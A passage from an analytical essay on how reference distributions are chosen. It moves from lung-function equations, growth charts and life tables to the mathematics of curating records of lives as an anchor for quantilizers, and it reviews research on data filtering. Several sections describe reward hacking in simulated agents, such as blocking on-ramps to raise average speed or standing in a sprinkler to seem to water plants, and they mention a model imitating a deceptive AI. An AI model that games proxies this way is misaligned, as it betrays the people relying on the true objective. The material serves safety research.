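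One such adjustment began as a remedy for discrimination. Marciniuk, Becker and colleagues (2023) recount in *Effect of Race and Ethnicity on Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* that the reference populations of the 1960s were mostly White men. In the 1970s, some Black applicants could not get jobs in American cotton mills because their lungs were smaller than the mills required. US regulators told employers to multiply the predicted values by 0.85 for Black applicants. If the White equation predicts 4.0 litres and a Black applicant blows out 3.1, he reaches 78% of the prediction, which many doctors would find worrying. With the adjustment, the prediction falls to 3.4 litres and he reaches a reassuring 91%. This helped him get a job in a dusty mill, but the higher percentage could later hide damage to his lungs.

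Researchers replaced the fixed factor with separate equations for each group. In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) published equations for four ethnic groups, using measurements from 74,187 people in 33 countries who had no history of smoking or respiratory symptoms. But people who grew up with poor food and polluted air can still meet those conditions. If one group has had more of both, the normal values its equation gives include some of the resulting damage.

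Death records offer a way to check a choice of reference population. Studies reviewed by Marciniuk and colleagues found that Black and White Americans of the same age, sex and height who could blow out the same amount of air had the same risk of dying. With race-specific equations, Black patients appeared to die more often than White patients at the same percentage of the predicted value, because the same percentage meant less air for a Black patient.

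Deprivation hasn't been shown to explain the whole difference in lung function between groups. In a study of London schoolchildren, differences remained after researchers allowed for chest size and family circumstances. South Asian children in London had lungs much like those of children in urban India, though rural Indian children differed. Equations made for a particular population also usually describe it more precisely. But a family's present income is weak evidence of what a mother ate during pregnancy, so adjusting for income can't rule out deprivation. The cause of the remaining gap is unsettled. Even so, a reference that describes a group accurately can be a poor guide to who needs treatment.

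The American Thoracic Society's statement *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023) recommends dropping race from the calculation of normal lung function and favours a newer equation called GLI Global. Researchers fitted it to the same people as the 2012 equations, without using race as a predictor, and gave extra weight to under-represented groups so that all four groups would count equally. These equal weights don't match the population of the world or of any country. The new equation is still a descriptive reference rather than a prescriptive standard. It keeps the same narrow definition of health, so it can still treat avoidable damage as normal, as Bhakta and colleagues acknowledge.

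Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023), in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, measured how the switch would change the results of 8,431 patients tested at one American medical centre. The table shows the share of patients with each kind of impairment. Restriction means the lungs hold too little air, obstruction means air flows out too slowly, and a nonspecific result is a low reading that fits neither pattern.

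| Patients and impairment | Race-specific equations | Race-neutral equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, restriction | 26.8% | 37.5% |
| Black, nonspecific | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| Black, obstruction | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| White, restriction | 22.6% | 18.0% |
| White, nonspecific | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| White, obstruction | 23.9% | 25.1% |

*Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found that the type or severity of impairment changed for 30% of Black patients and 24% of White patients under the new equations. Black patients had fewer normal results, while White and Hispanic patients had more.

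Some of the new labels seem to be correct. In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, Black patients whose results changed from normal to abnormal under the race-neutral equation followed a similar course over time to Black patients whose results were abnormal under both equations. The old labels could also be arbitrary. In Harvard Public Health's *Researchers tried to fix a racist lung test. It got complicated*, lung specialist Aaron Baugh described a worker with severe symptoms whose results were normal while the clinic had him recorded as Black. When he mentioned that one of his parents was White, staff changed the entry, and the same measurements then indicated significant disability.

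The objections are mostly about what happens after the test. Harvard Public Health reports an estimate that as many as 12.5 million Americans could get a revised diagnosis. About 750,000 Black people might no longer qualify as firefighters, though most of them probably never wanted the job. Disability payments could rise by $1.1 billion a year for Black veterans and fall by more than $500 million for White veterans. In January 2024, the Veterans Health Administration paused the change after about 30% of its laboratories had switched, because a study suggested that surgeons would recommend lung cancer operations to fewer Black patients. Other doctors replied that the old equations may have led surgeons to operate on patients whose lungs were too weak.

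Most, but not all, participants in the American Thoracic Society's workshop supported the recommendation. In *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, a small national survey, 64% of respondents preferred race-neutral equations and 9% preferred race-specific ones.

Much of the difficulty comes from using one number for several decisions. A lower prediction helps a man get hired but makes it harder for him to get treatment or compensation. An AI anchored to a single set of lives would have this problem across far more decisions, so designers couldn't judge a change in the weights by its effect on just one decision.

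### The lowest death rates anywhere

WHO's standards describe real children, but the Global Burden of Disease study measures early deaths against a standard that no population has met. The study estimates how much healthy life people lose to each disease and injury. To count the years lost when someone dies, its researchers need a figure for how much longer that person could have lived. They take the lowest death rate recorded at each age in any population of more than five million and combine these rates into a single reference life table. Life expectancy at birth in this table was 86.0 years in the 2010 edition and 88.9 years in the 2019 edition, the latter higher than in any country. Under the 2019 table, a person who dies at 70 loses about 21 years.

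Combining the lowest death rates from different countries can produce a population that doesn't exist. Suppose that in one country, 1% of people die in childhood and 20% of the survivors die in middle age, so 79% reach old age. In another, the rates are 5% and 10%, so 86% reach old age. Combining the lower rate at each stage gives 1% and 10%, so 89% reach old age, more than in either country.

The researchers use one table for everyone so that deaths at the same age count equally. In 1994, Christopher Murray, who helped found the study, argued that a 40-year-old woman's death should count the same in the slums of Bogotá as in a rich suburb of Boston. With local tables, a newborn's death where life expectancy is 55 would count as 55 lost years instead of 88.9, so poor children's deaths would count for less because the people around them died young. Race-specific lung equations can understate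 harm in much the same way.

The researchers still had to decide which differences between groups were natural. The first edition set life expectancy at 82.5 years for women and 80 for men, although women in rich countries were outliving men by about seven years. Murray attributed much of that gap to avoidable risks such as men's smoking, drinking and injuries at work, so he kept only the part he took to be biological. The 2010 edition used the same life expectancy for both sexes.

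The life table works well as a target, but it couldn't serve as an anchor because nobody has lived in the population it describes. Combining the best parts of different societies is also riskier for wellbeing than for death rates. One country could plausibly achieve low death rates at every age, but it is less clear that people could have both the close family ties of a village nobody leaves and the freedom of a city anyone can leave.

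### Boorse, Kingma and the choice of class

Philosophers have long argued about whether anyone can define normal health without making a value judgement. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), Christopher Boorse defends a definition that he considers free of values:

1. Choose a reference class, a natural class of organisms with the same functional design. For humans, this is one sex within one age group.
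2. Find what each part or process of the body typically contributes to survival and reproduction in that class. That contribution is its normal function.
3. Count an internal state as a disease if it reduces a function below the typical level, or if something in the environment has limited the function.
4. Define health as the absence of disease.

By this definition, infertility can be a disease in a woman of 25 but not in a woman of 70, because infertility is typical at 70. The answer is supposed to depend on statistics and biology, not on anyone's opinion of having children.

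Boorse recognised that common damage could count as normal. Tooth decay and lungs irritated by polluted air may be nearly universal, which is why the third step mentions the environment. He later added that what is typical must be judged over a long time, so that a disaster affecting everyone at once wouldn't redefine health. But someone has to decide how long, much as designers of a reference distribution have to choose a period.

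In *What Is It to Be Healthy?* (2007), Elselijn Kingma challenges Boorse's first step. A 55-year-old miner whose lungs are scarred by dust illustrates her objection. He has a disease when compared with other men of 55, but he may be normal among miners of that age. Boorse therefore needs a reason to group people by age and sex but not by occupation. He can't reply that miners' lungs are unhealthy, because health is what he is trying to define. People can be grouped in countless ways, and Kingma argues that the facts alone don't determine which is right, so the choice involves a value judgement.

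In *A Second Rebuttal on Health* (2014), Boorse replied to Kingma and other critics that biology supplies the reference classes. Infants differ from adults, and women from men, in how their bodies are designed to work, and physiologists need those distinctions whatever they value. Miners don't form a reference class because their bodies have no separate design. This answers the miner case well, but it helps less when people disagree about which differences belong to the design, as lung researchers do when they ask how much of the gap between groups comes from deprivation.

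A more modest defence is that once we have chosen a class, whether someone falls below its typical level is a matter of fact. That seems right, but Kingma can accept it, since she objects to the claim that the class is chosen without values. Her objection is even stronger for human lives, because biology gives some guidance about what lungs are for but doesn't supply a functional design for a whole life. Designers who choose a reference class of lives have to make a value judgement, and they should state it.

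### From a few measurements to whole lives

The most useful lesson for a reference distribution of flourishing probably comes from WHO, which chose the children for its growth charts by their circumstances. A curator could likewise choose people who had enough to eat, were physically safe and were free to leave, and include those who were unhappy anyway. The collection would then show how lives vary when people face no obvious obstacles. If the curator kept only the happiest people, ordinary sadness would look abnormal, just as ordinary shortness would in a chart based only on tall children.

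WHO could be strict because it was measuring only a few traits, such as length, weight and head size. A life can go badly in many more ways. If a curator checks ten areas of life and each check independently removes a fifth of the records, only about 11% remain. Such strictness also weakens the quantilizer's guarantee, a problem WHO never had to consider.

Lung researchers could also check their equations against deaths, which don't depend on anyone's definition of normal lungs. Wellbeing has no equally clear check. People who live longer don't always live better, and adaptive preferences can distort people's reports of their own wellbeing.

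The biggest difference is that an AI could search for false ways to match a reference distribution, whereas babies don't try to match a growth chart. Adults sometimes have a reason to cheat on a medical test. Someone claiming disability could blow weakly into a spirometer, but a technician is there to urge them on. An AI told to bring every child up to the WHO's median weight for their age could overfeed the short ones. Their weights would look ideal on that chart, and only a second chart, of weight for height, would show that they were fat. An AI optimizing whole lives could exploit any trait that nobody had thought to check with a second chart.

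## How removing bad lives changes the safety guarantee

Removing bad lives from the reference distribution could make it a worse anchor for an AI, even though it would look like a much better model to follow. A curator as strict as WHO would keep only about 6% of the lives on record, and the remaining collection would contain hardly any famine, slavery or child deaths. But a quantilizer already passes over openly miserable lives, because the wellbeing classifier gives them low scores. The anchor is needed to protect against false goods, which score well. If a curator deletes the miserable lives but not the false goods, the false goods make up a larger share of what remains.

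Removing bad lives can therefore again allow the exploitation that designers hoped to prevent by anchoring. How much it allows depends on how many lives the curator removes and whether that also removes the false goods.

### How much likelier an outcome can become

Let D(x) be the weight of life x in the original reference distribution, and a the retained share. After the removals, the weights of the kept lives have to add up to 1 again, so each one grows from D(x) to D(x)/a. A quantilizer then draws from the top fraction q of the curated set, which can multiply a life's weight by at most another 1/q, as Carey proves in a short lemma. Writing Q(x) for the probability that the quantilizer picks x,

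Q(x) ≤ D(x)/(aq)

With q = 0.05 and no curation, a life can become at most 20 times likelier than it was in the record. If the curator first keeps 21% of the lives, the limit rises to 1/(0.21 × 0.05), or about 95. Over three successive choices, the limit for the whole sequence rises from 8,000 to about 860,000.

The formula also applies when a curator lowers the weight of bad lives without deleting them. If half of the lives keep their full weight and the other half keep a tenth of it, then a = 0.55, and each untouched life counts about 1.8 times as much as before.

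The bound on harm changes by the same factor. Hidden costs that are small on average in the original collection may not be small on average in the curated one. If designers know only that the original average is at most k, the kept lives could account for all the hidden costs, and their average could be as high as k/a. The limit on the quantilizer's expected hidden cost then rises from k/q to k/(aq).

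KL divergence shows the same loss on a logarithmic scale. Let D′(x) = D(x)/a be the weight of a kept life in the curated set. For any policy π that chooses only kept lives,

KL(π, D) = Σ π(x) ln[π(x)/(a D′(x))] = KL(π, D′) + ln(1/a)

With a = 0.21, the extra term is about 1.56 nats. A system that stays within 2 nats of the curated set may be up to 3.56 nats from the lives people actually lived. Designers who monitor only its distance from the curated set won't notice this larger gap.

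Curation affects a system with a KL penalty and a fixed coefficient β less than it affects a quantilizer. Under the penalty, the odds between two lives depend only on their own weights and scores, so deleting a third life doesn't change them. The new probabilities are therefore the old ones conditioned on picking a kept life. If the system already picked kept lives 80% of the time, each of those lives becomes 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as likely. A quantilizer changes more because q is a fraction of whatever collection it receives, so keeping a fifth of the lives leaves it a fifth as many candidates to choose from.

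Designers can offset this by raising q. If they keep 21% of the lives and want the original limit of 20, they should set q to 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24. If the curator deleted the lives with the lowest classifier scores, the agent is then the same as it would have been without curation, because the top 24% of the top 21% is the top 5%. Deleting lives by the classifier's own scores therefore has the same effect as lowering q.

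### An example with 10,000 lives

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 equally weighted lives, of which 100 are false goods, and the agent draws from the top 5%, or 500 lives. In the worst case, all 100 false goods are among those 500, so they make up at most 20% of the lives the agent draws from.

If a curator keeps 2,100 lives, 2,000 sound ones and all 100 false goods, the top 5% is 105 lives, of which 100 could be false goods. The ceiling on their share of the top 5% has risen from 20% to 95%, even though the curator added no bad lives.

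Suppose the curator also runs an independent check that removes nine in ten false goods and none of the 2,000 sound lives. The collection shrinks to 2,010 lives (20.1% of the original), including 10 false goods. The top 5% is about 100 lives, so the ceiling is about 10%. If the designers also raise q to keep the product aq at 0.05, the agent again draws from 500 lives, and the ceiling falls to 2%.

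In general, let f be the share of false goods in the original collection and s the fraction of them that survive the filter. The curated collection then contains false goods in the proportion sf/a, and the ceiling on the agent's choices goes from

f/q to sf/(aq)

with neither figure able to exceed 100%. Curation lowers the ceiling only if s is less than a. Because a is the average survival rate of all the lives, false goods and others together, this is the same as saying that false goods must survive less often than the other lives do. A filter that removes 79% of lives has to remove more than 79% of the false goods to do any good.

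The table gives the figures for four retained shares, with false goods at 1% of lives and q = 0.05.

| Retained share | Growth in each kept life's weight | Added KL divergence | Ceiling if every false good survives | False goods the filter must catch to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 1.05 times | 0.05 nats | 21% | 5% |
| 50% | 2 times | 0.69 nats | 40% | 50% |
| 21% | 4.8 times | 1.56 nats | 95% | 79% |
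| 6% | 17 times | 2.81 nats | 100% | 94% |

Removing the 5% of lives that ended in torture or starvation barely changes the guarantee's ceiling, even if the curator misses every false good. Keeping only lives that look admirable weakens the guarantee much more.

False goods often survive curation because they look good. The raters in the earlier example gave the landowner 9 out of 10, so they would keep him if they acted as curators. Choosing people by their circumstances, as WHO did, wouldn't remove him either, because his circumstances were excellent. Catching the lives that the classifier overrates requires an independent check. Estate accounts that show who grew the grain could expose the landowner, but a second reading of his diary probably wouldn't. If a check relies on the same evidence as the classifier, its 90% success rate on a test sample may not hold for the highest-scoring false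 goods, which are the ones the agent is most likely to pick.

All these percentages are ceilings. The risk reaches 95% only if all 100 false goods are among the 105 highest scorers. If they are spread evenly through the 2,100 highest-scoring lives in the original collection, and the curator keeps exactly those lives, false goods fill about 5% of the agent's choices both before and after curation, even though the ceiling rises nearly fivefold. The true figure will probably be somewhere between these cases, because a search for high scores favours overrated lives. Designers can't calculate it without knowing where the false goods rank, and if they knew that, they could identify those lives and delete them.

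### Protection that depends on correlation

Most of a classifier's errors are matters of degree, but counting false goods treats every life as either sound or falsely scored. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead describes a score by how well it tracks the truth on average. The paper starts from a reference policy, a rule for acting that people already accept, such as ordinary human driving. A score is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions this policy produces. The paper defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy gets.

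In one of the paper's tasks, an AI controls a few of the cars on a motorway. The proxy rewards average speed, which is correlated with shorter commutes when people drive normally. A system trained to maximize the proxy parks its cars on the on-ramps. This breaks the correlation, because traffic on the motorway moves fast while the drivers stuck behind the parked cars wait indefinitely.

Their theorem limits how much harm such a change can do. With both gains measured from the reference policy's average, in standard deviations under that policy,

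true gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average, over the new policy's choices, of how many times likelier each choice has become, minus 1. It is far more sensitive to rare outcomes than KL is. If every choice a system makes has become a thousand times likelier, its KL divergence is about 6.9 and its χ² divergence is 999.

The proof subtracts r times the standardized true reward from the standardized score, which leaves the part of the score that the true reward doesn't predict. Under the reference policy, this remainder has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's mean by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any gain in score beyond that limit must come from a gain in the true reward.

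Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on this result in five simulated tasks. Besides traffic, they used a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political damage from restrictions, and an insulin controller whose proxy put saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health. They also trained a chatbot using a small model of human preferences as the proxy and a larger model as the true reward. In the last task, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy gives it extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

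| Task | Reference policy | Proxy without a penalty | Proxy with a χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The system always did worse than the reference policy without a penalty and better with one, though in the pandemic task it got only about a tenth of the available improvement. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers reported results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. Designers of a wellbeing classifier couldn't choose the strength that way, since they can't measure the true reward directly.

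The penalties in the table apply to both a system's actions and the situations they lead to. Penalizing only unusual actions failed to beat the reference policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. A controller that gave slightly less insulin than usual at each step stayed close to normal behaviour, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. For a reference distribution of lives, this is a reason to compare both an AI's decisions and the lives that result from them with the record.

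Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some tasks, a better policy exists but the theorem's bound can never guarantee any improvement. A system that follows the penalty is protected from doing worse than the reference policy, but it may have to keep to that policy. The theorem also doesn't apply to a policy that does anything the reference policy never does.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

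Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more cautious approach. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, find the one under which a given policy does worst, and train the system to do as well as possible in that case. In standard deviations, the result is

true gain ≥ r × score gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − score gain²)

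After dividing by r, the penalty for departing from the reference policy is √(1 − r²)/r per unit of score, compared with √(1 − r²) under the earlier method. For r = 0.9, the penalties are similar, at 0.48 and 0.44. For r = 0.3, they are 3.2 and 0.95, so the newer method discourages departures far more strongly when the proxy is poor.

Across the same five tasks, the newer method had a better worst case than the earlier one. In traffic, the worst case improved from about 19,600 standard deviations below the reference policy to 268 below, which is still terrible. But the newer method's caution also meant that it earned less true reward in traffic, the tomato task and the chatbot. The better choice depends on whether the designers care more about the likely result or the worst possible one. For an AI that shapes whole lives, the worst case probably deserves more weight.

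Some of the improvement came from better measurement. Both methods use a neural network to estimate how much likelier each situation has become. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method had trained this network too little, so its system still spent about 0.04% of its time in traffic situations that the reference policy never produced. A correlation measured under the reference policies places no limit on how bad such situations can be. After curation, the deleted lives are also outside the reference distribution. A perfect anchor would never let an AI choose them, but an approximate one might let it drift into a kind of life that the curator removed, and the correlation measured on the kept lives doesn't limit how bad that life could be.

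### What happens to a correlation of 0.80

Both guarantees take the reference policy as given, so the effect of curation must be calculated separately. We can apply the guarantees to lives by treating the choice of one life as a single action and a random draw from the reference distribution as the reference policy. Suppose the classifier's scores and the true quality of lives are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.80, and the curator keeps the highest-scoring half of the lives.

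Selecting people by a score usually weakens the correlation between that score and anything else. Statisticians call this range restriction. An entrance exam may predict grades well among all applicants, but among the students a university admits, everyone did well on the exam, and the remaining differences in their marks say less about who will get good grades. If u is the standard deviation of the scores after selection divided by the one before, the new correlation is

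r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For the top half of a normal distribution, u is about 0.60. The correlation therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.48/0.77, or about 0.63.

In standardized units, the penalty for departing from the reference rises from 0.60 to 0.78 under the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and from 0.75 to 1.24 under that of Liu and colleagues. The scores that remain after removing bad lives are less spread out, so a standard deviation equals fewer points. In the original points, the Laidlaw penalty falls from 0.60 to 0.47. Designers who compared the two settings in points might wrongly conclude that the curated set needed less protection.

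The classifier still judges each life as accurately as before. Among the kept lives, each extra point of score still goes with 0.8 points of true quality, and the unexplained part of true quality still has a standard deviation of 0.6. But the curator has removed much of the real difference between good and bad lives, so errors account for a larger share of the difference that remains. The planner bases its choices on that remaining difference.

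A curator who could see the true quality of every life and kept the better half would also lower the correlation to about 0.63, because the formula treats score and true quality alike. The kept lives would average 0.80 standard deviations better than the original average, compared with 0.64 when the curator selects by score. So a fall in the correlation isn't evidence of bad curation, but designers still have to stop using the old figure.

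Assuming too high a correlation can make a system perform much worse. In the tomato task, Liu and colleagues trained one system on the assumption that the correlation, r, was 0.9 and another on the assumption that it was 0.7. Under the worst reward consistent with a correlation of 0.7, the first system scored 7.6 standard deviations below the reference policy and the second scored 1.3 below. On the true reward, they scored 0.37 and 0.16 respectively, while the reference policy scored about 6. Systems trained with r between 0.2 and 0.6 all beat the reference policy on that task. The researchers say there is no principled way to choose r, and suggest starting with a moderate value when the correlation is unknown.

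The newer bound also shows how curation affects a quantilizer. With q = 0.05 and the full collection, χ² is 1/q − 1, or 19. If the normal model is right, the agent's choices are 1.65 standard deviations better than the average life. If the designers know only the correlation, the bound allows the choices to be 0.65 standard deviations worse than average. If the curator first keeps the top half by score and the agent takes the top 5% of that, aq is 0.025 and χ² from the original collection is 39. The expected gain under the normal model rises slightly, to 1.87, but the worst case the bound allows falls from −0.65 to −1.60.

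If the designers obtained accurate ratings for a sample of the kept half, and these confirmed its average quality, its spread and the correlation of 0.63, the floor would rise to about −0.25, which is better than with no curation. As with the false goods, the improvement would come from information that the classifier's scores didn't provide.

### Asking for a good person

Designers might avoid the archive and instead ask a language model what a good person would do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests this as a natural source for a quantilizer's reference distribution. A developer trains a model on human writing, tells it that it is a good person with a certain task, and has it describe its plan. The model's representation of human behaviour serves as the original distribution, and the prompt excludes people who don't fit the description.

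The same reasoning applies when a prompt describes the kind of person the model should imitate. If the description fits a fraction *a* of the people the model can imitate, then by Bayes' rule the prompt multiplies the probability of any one of them by at most 1/*a*. A curator can count the lives left in an archive, but nobody has a list of the people a prompt removes, so *a* is hard to measure.

The more serious problem, which the post warns about, is that the model may imitate someone who wrongly believes they are good, since such a person also satisfies the prompt. Suppose 30% of the people a model can imitate are good, 10% do harm while feeling sure of their own goodness, and the rest don't think of themselves as especially good. If the prompt keeps everyone who would call themselves good, it keeps 40%, and the harmful group's share rises from 10% to 25%. A slaveholder who wrote of his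 kindness to the people he owned would pass. A curator with an archive could compare his letters with what those people said, if anyone had recorded it, but the prompt makes no such comparison.

Selecting for ability as well as goodness shrinks the share of people being imitated further. If a fifth of the imitated people count as good, and 1% of those are also extremely capable, a is 0.002, so a plan can become up to 500 times more likely. Picking the best of 20 answers can multiply that by up to 20, for a total factor of 10,000. The post gives the example of a gifted biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely. With enough samples, the model might even imitate a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist. This false good would pass any filter based on how good a person sounds.

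According to the post, quantilizing adds little to a model of human behaviour, because whatever makes the agent more powerful also makes it more dangerous. One reply is that quantilizers are safer than agents that don't use such a model, provided that the training data are safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. On this view, unsafe training data are a bigger danger than the statistical risk from filtering. This seems right for prompts, because a small value of a does little harm if the harmful people were never in the data.

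Another reply is that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no upper limit. Strictly, the guarantee requires only that the average hidden cost be small, but designers may be unable to check that average. If one plan in a million has a hidden cost of ten million and the rest have none, the average is 10, but a random sample of a thousand plans will almost certainly contain only plans with no hidden cost.

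A third proposal from the replies is to ask only for the work of a fairly good biologist, and to train the model on its own answers so that the work it produces as "fairly good" gradually improves. Each step would be small, but the cuts multiply. Suppose each round in effect discards the lower-scoring half of what the model would have produced. After ten rounds, the fraction kept, a, is 1/1,024. If false goods began as one case in 2,000 and survived every round, they would now make up about half of the model's output, even though no single round more than doubled their share.

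## What a model loses when bad lives are missing from its data

The calculations so far treat the reference distribution as a list with a known weight for every life. In practice, designers would probably train a model on the records and use the probabilities it produces, because no archive covers every situation an AI will meet. Curation then not only changes the weights but also leaves the model with fewer examples, and hardly any of lives going wrong.

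Records of lives can serve as an anchor that limits what the AI may choose, or as training data for a wellbeing classifier that tells good lives from bad ones. Removing famine and slavery narrows the anchor, as the curator intended, but it also leaves a classifier trained on the same collection without examples of the lives that are most important to recognise.

Suppose an archive holds records of 1,000 women who never complained. Of these, 400 were content and 600 were afraid of a husband or an employer. A classifier trained on all the records can learn that silence means little by itself, and that other details, such as unexplained injuries, matter more. If a curator first deletes the records of the 600 frightened women, every uncomplaining woman left was content. A classifier trained on the rest will treat silence as a nearly certain sign of a good life, and a planner that maximizes the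 classifier's score may produce people who never complain.

No one appears to have tested this on records of lives. The closest evidence comes from language models whose developers added or removed unpleasant text.

### Training on an abusive forum

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small language models, each with about a billion parameters. Each model's training data included the same amount of filtered web text. The researchers added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that these made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained two models on each mixture.

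The more forum text a model was trained on, the better it recognised toxic statements. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxicity from the activity of individual components of the models. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% forum text than in the one with none, but the mixed model also had more components whose probes were especially accurate.

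A network with fewer internal dimensions than concepts has to store several concepts along overlapping directions. In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues trained a tiny network to store twelve patterns in four dimensions. A pattern with few examples overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as they added examples. If toxicity works the same way in larger models, filtering out nearly all toxic text makes it harder to adjust a model's toxicity without affecting something else.

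They tested this by trying to make the finished models less toxic. They used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. They also prompted the models to answer respectfully and tried two kinds of further training. The table compares the model trained on no forum text with the one trained on 10% forum text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and prediction error measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

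| Treatment | Toxicity, no forum text | Toxicity, 10% forum text | Prediction error, no forum text | Prediction error, 10% forum text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
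| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The mixed model, whose training data included the forum text, was more toxic than the clean model without treatment but less toxic with every treatment. Weak steering made the mixed model less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, with much less damage to its predictions. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where the weakly steered mixed model only matched the clean model under medium steering. Steering helped most at about 10% forum text, though models with more of it still did better than the clean one.

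Under strong steering, prompts designed to draw out harmful answers succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the mixed one. With only 200 prompts, chance could explain that gap. The mixed models were also trained on more text in total, which may account for some of their improvement on tests of general knowledge.

The forum text made the untreated model worse, and that model corresponds to the anchor in a reference distribution. But the same text improved the ability to recognise toxicity, which corresponds to the classifier's job. The forum posts weren't labelled as bad, so labelled examples might work even better.

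### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering can nevertheless work very well. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents about areas of biology that someone could misuse. Their stricter filter, a list of keywords, removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. The filtered models knew much less about those areas than unfiltered models and did about as well on unrelated tests.

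The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the finished models on about 300 million tokens of specialist text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models trained on unfiltered data and given safety training afterwards. The filtered models could still use the information when it was included in the prompt. The researchers also tried adding documents rewritten to contain false information, but found no convincing evidence that this worked better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on tests of dangerous knowledge.

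Filtering out toxic text seems to have a less lasting effect. O'Brien and colleagues discuss the forum experiment along with work by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, who also found that filtered models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien's team tested Maini's models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist further harmful training better than the unfiltered versions.

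They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model can't work it out once those documents are gone. Toxicity is a tendency that doesn't require precise knowledge, so removing the worst examples doesn't prevent it. They call this speculation, and no experiment has compared filtering out knowledge with filtering out toxicity on the same models.

If the distinction holds for lives, deleting every record of bonded labour could do more harm than good. A planner might still come up with ways to dominate people, since ordinary lives include plenty of giving and obeying orders. But the classifier would lack the specialist knowledge needed to recognise bondage, such as how a landowner keeps a debt from ever shrinking. Restoring that knowledge later might take a lot of training. Designers could give the classifier relevant history each time it judges a life, but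 they would have to know which history to include.

### What a filter takes for quality

A curator with millions of records would have to automate most decisions, and an automatic filter may remove lives for reasons that have little to do with how they went. Developers of language models have used such filters for years to select "high-quality" text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, an early large language model. The filter scored each text by how closely it resembled books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit, as opposed to a random sample of the web.

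They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher, but each effect was modest. They estimated that a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 9 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar school in a wholly rural county where 20% do. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

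The scores had little to do with other kinds of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. Among prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored below non-fiction. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, those about the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about 5 points. A letter from the laundress to her sister about the family's dinner would probably score low.

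Later studies partly support these findings. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who had made the sites, then ran ten filters on other pages from them. Several quality filters gave slightly lower scores to people in less prestigious occupations. One of the ten filters, meant to keep only English text, removed pages linked to East Asia 2.4 times as often as pages linked to Northern Europe, in some cases because the East Asian pages also contained another language. But countries' filter scores were not significantly related to national income. Lucy and colleagues also expected organisations, which can afford editors, to score higher than individuals, but found the opposite.

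*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined how automatic filters treat African American Language, a variety of English used by many Black Americans. Of 16 filters, 13 were more likely to remove texts identified as African American Language than texts identified as the English associated with White Americans. However, the classifier that identified the texts made many mistakes. When native speakers checked texts from another collection that it had rated with similar confidence, they found features of African American Language in fewer than a third. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The comparison may therefore reflect how filters treat such lists as much as how they treat people's speech.

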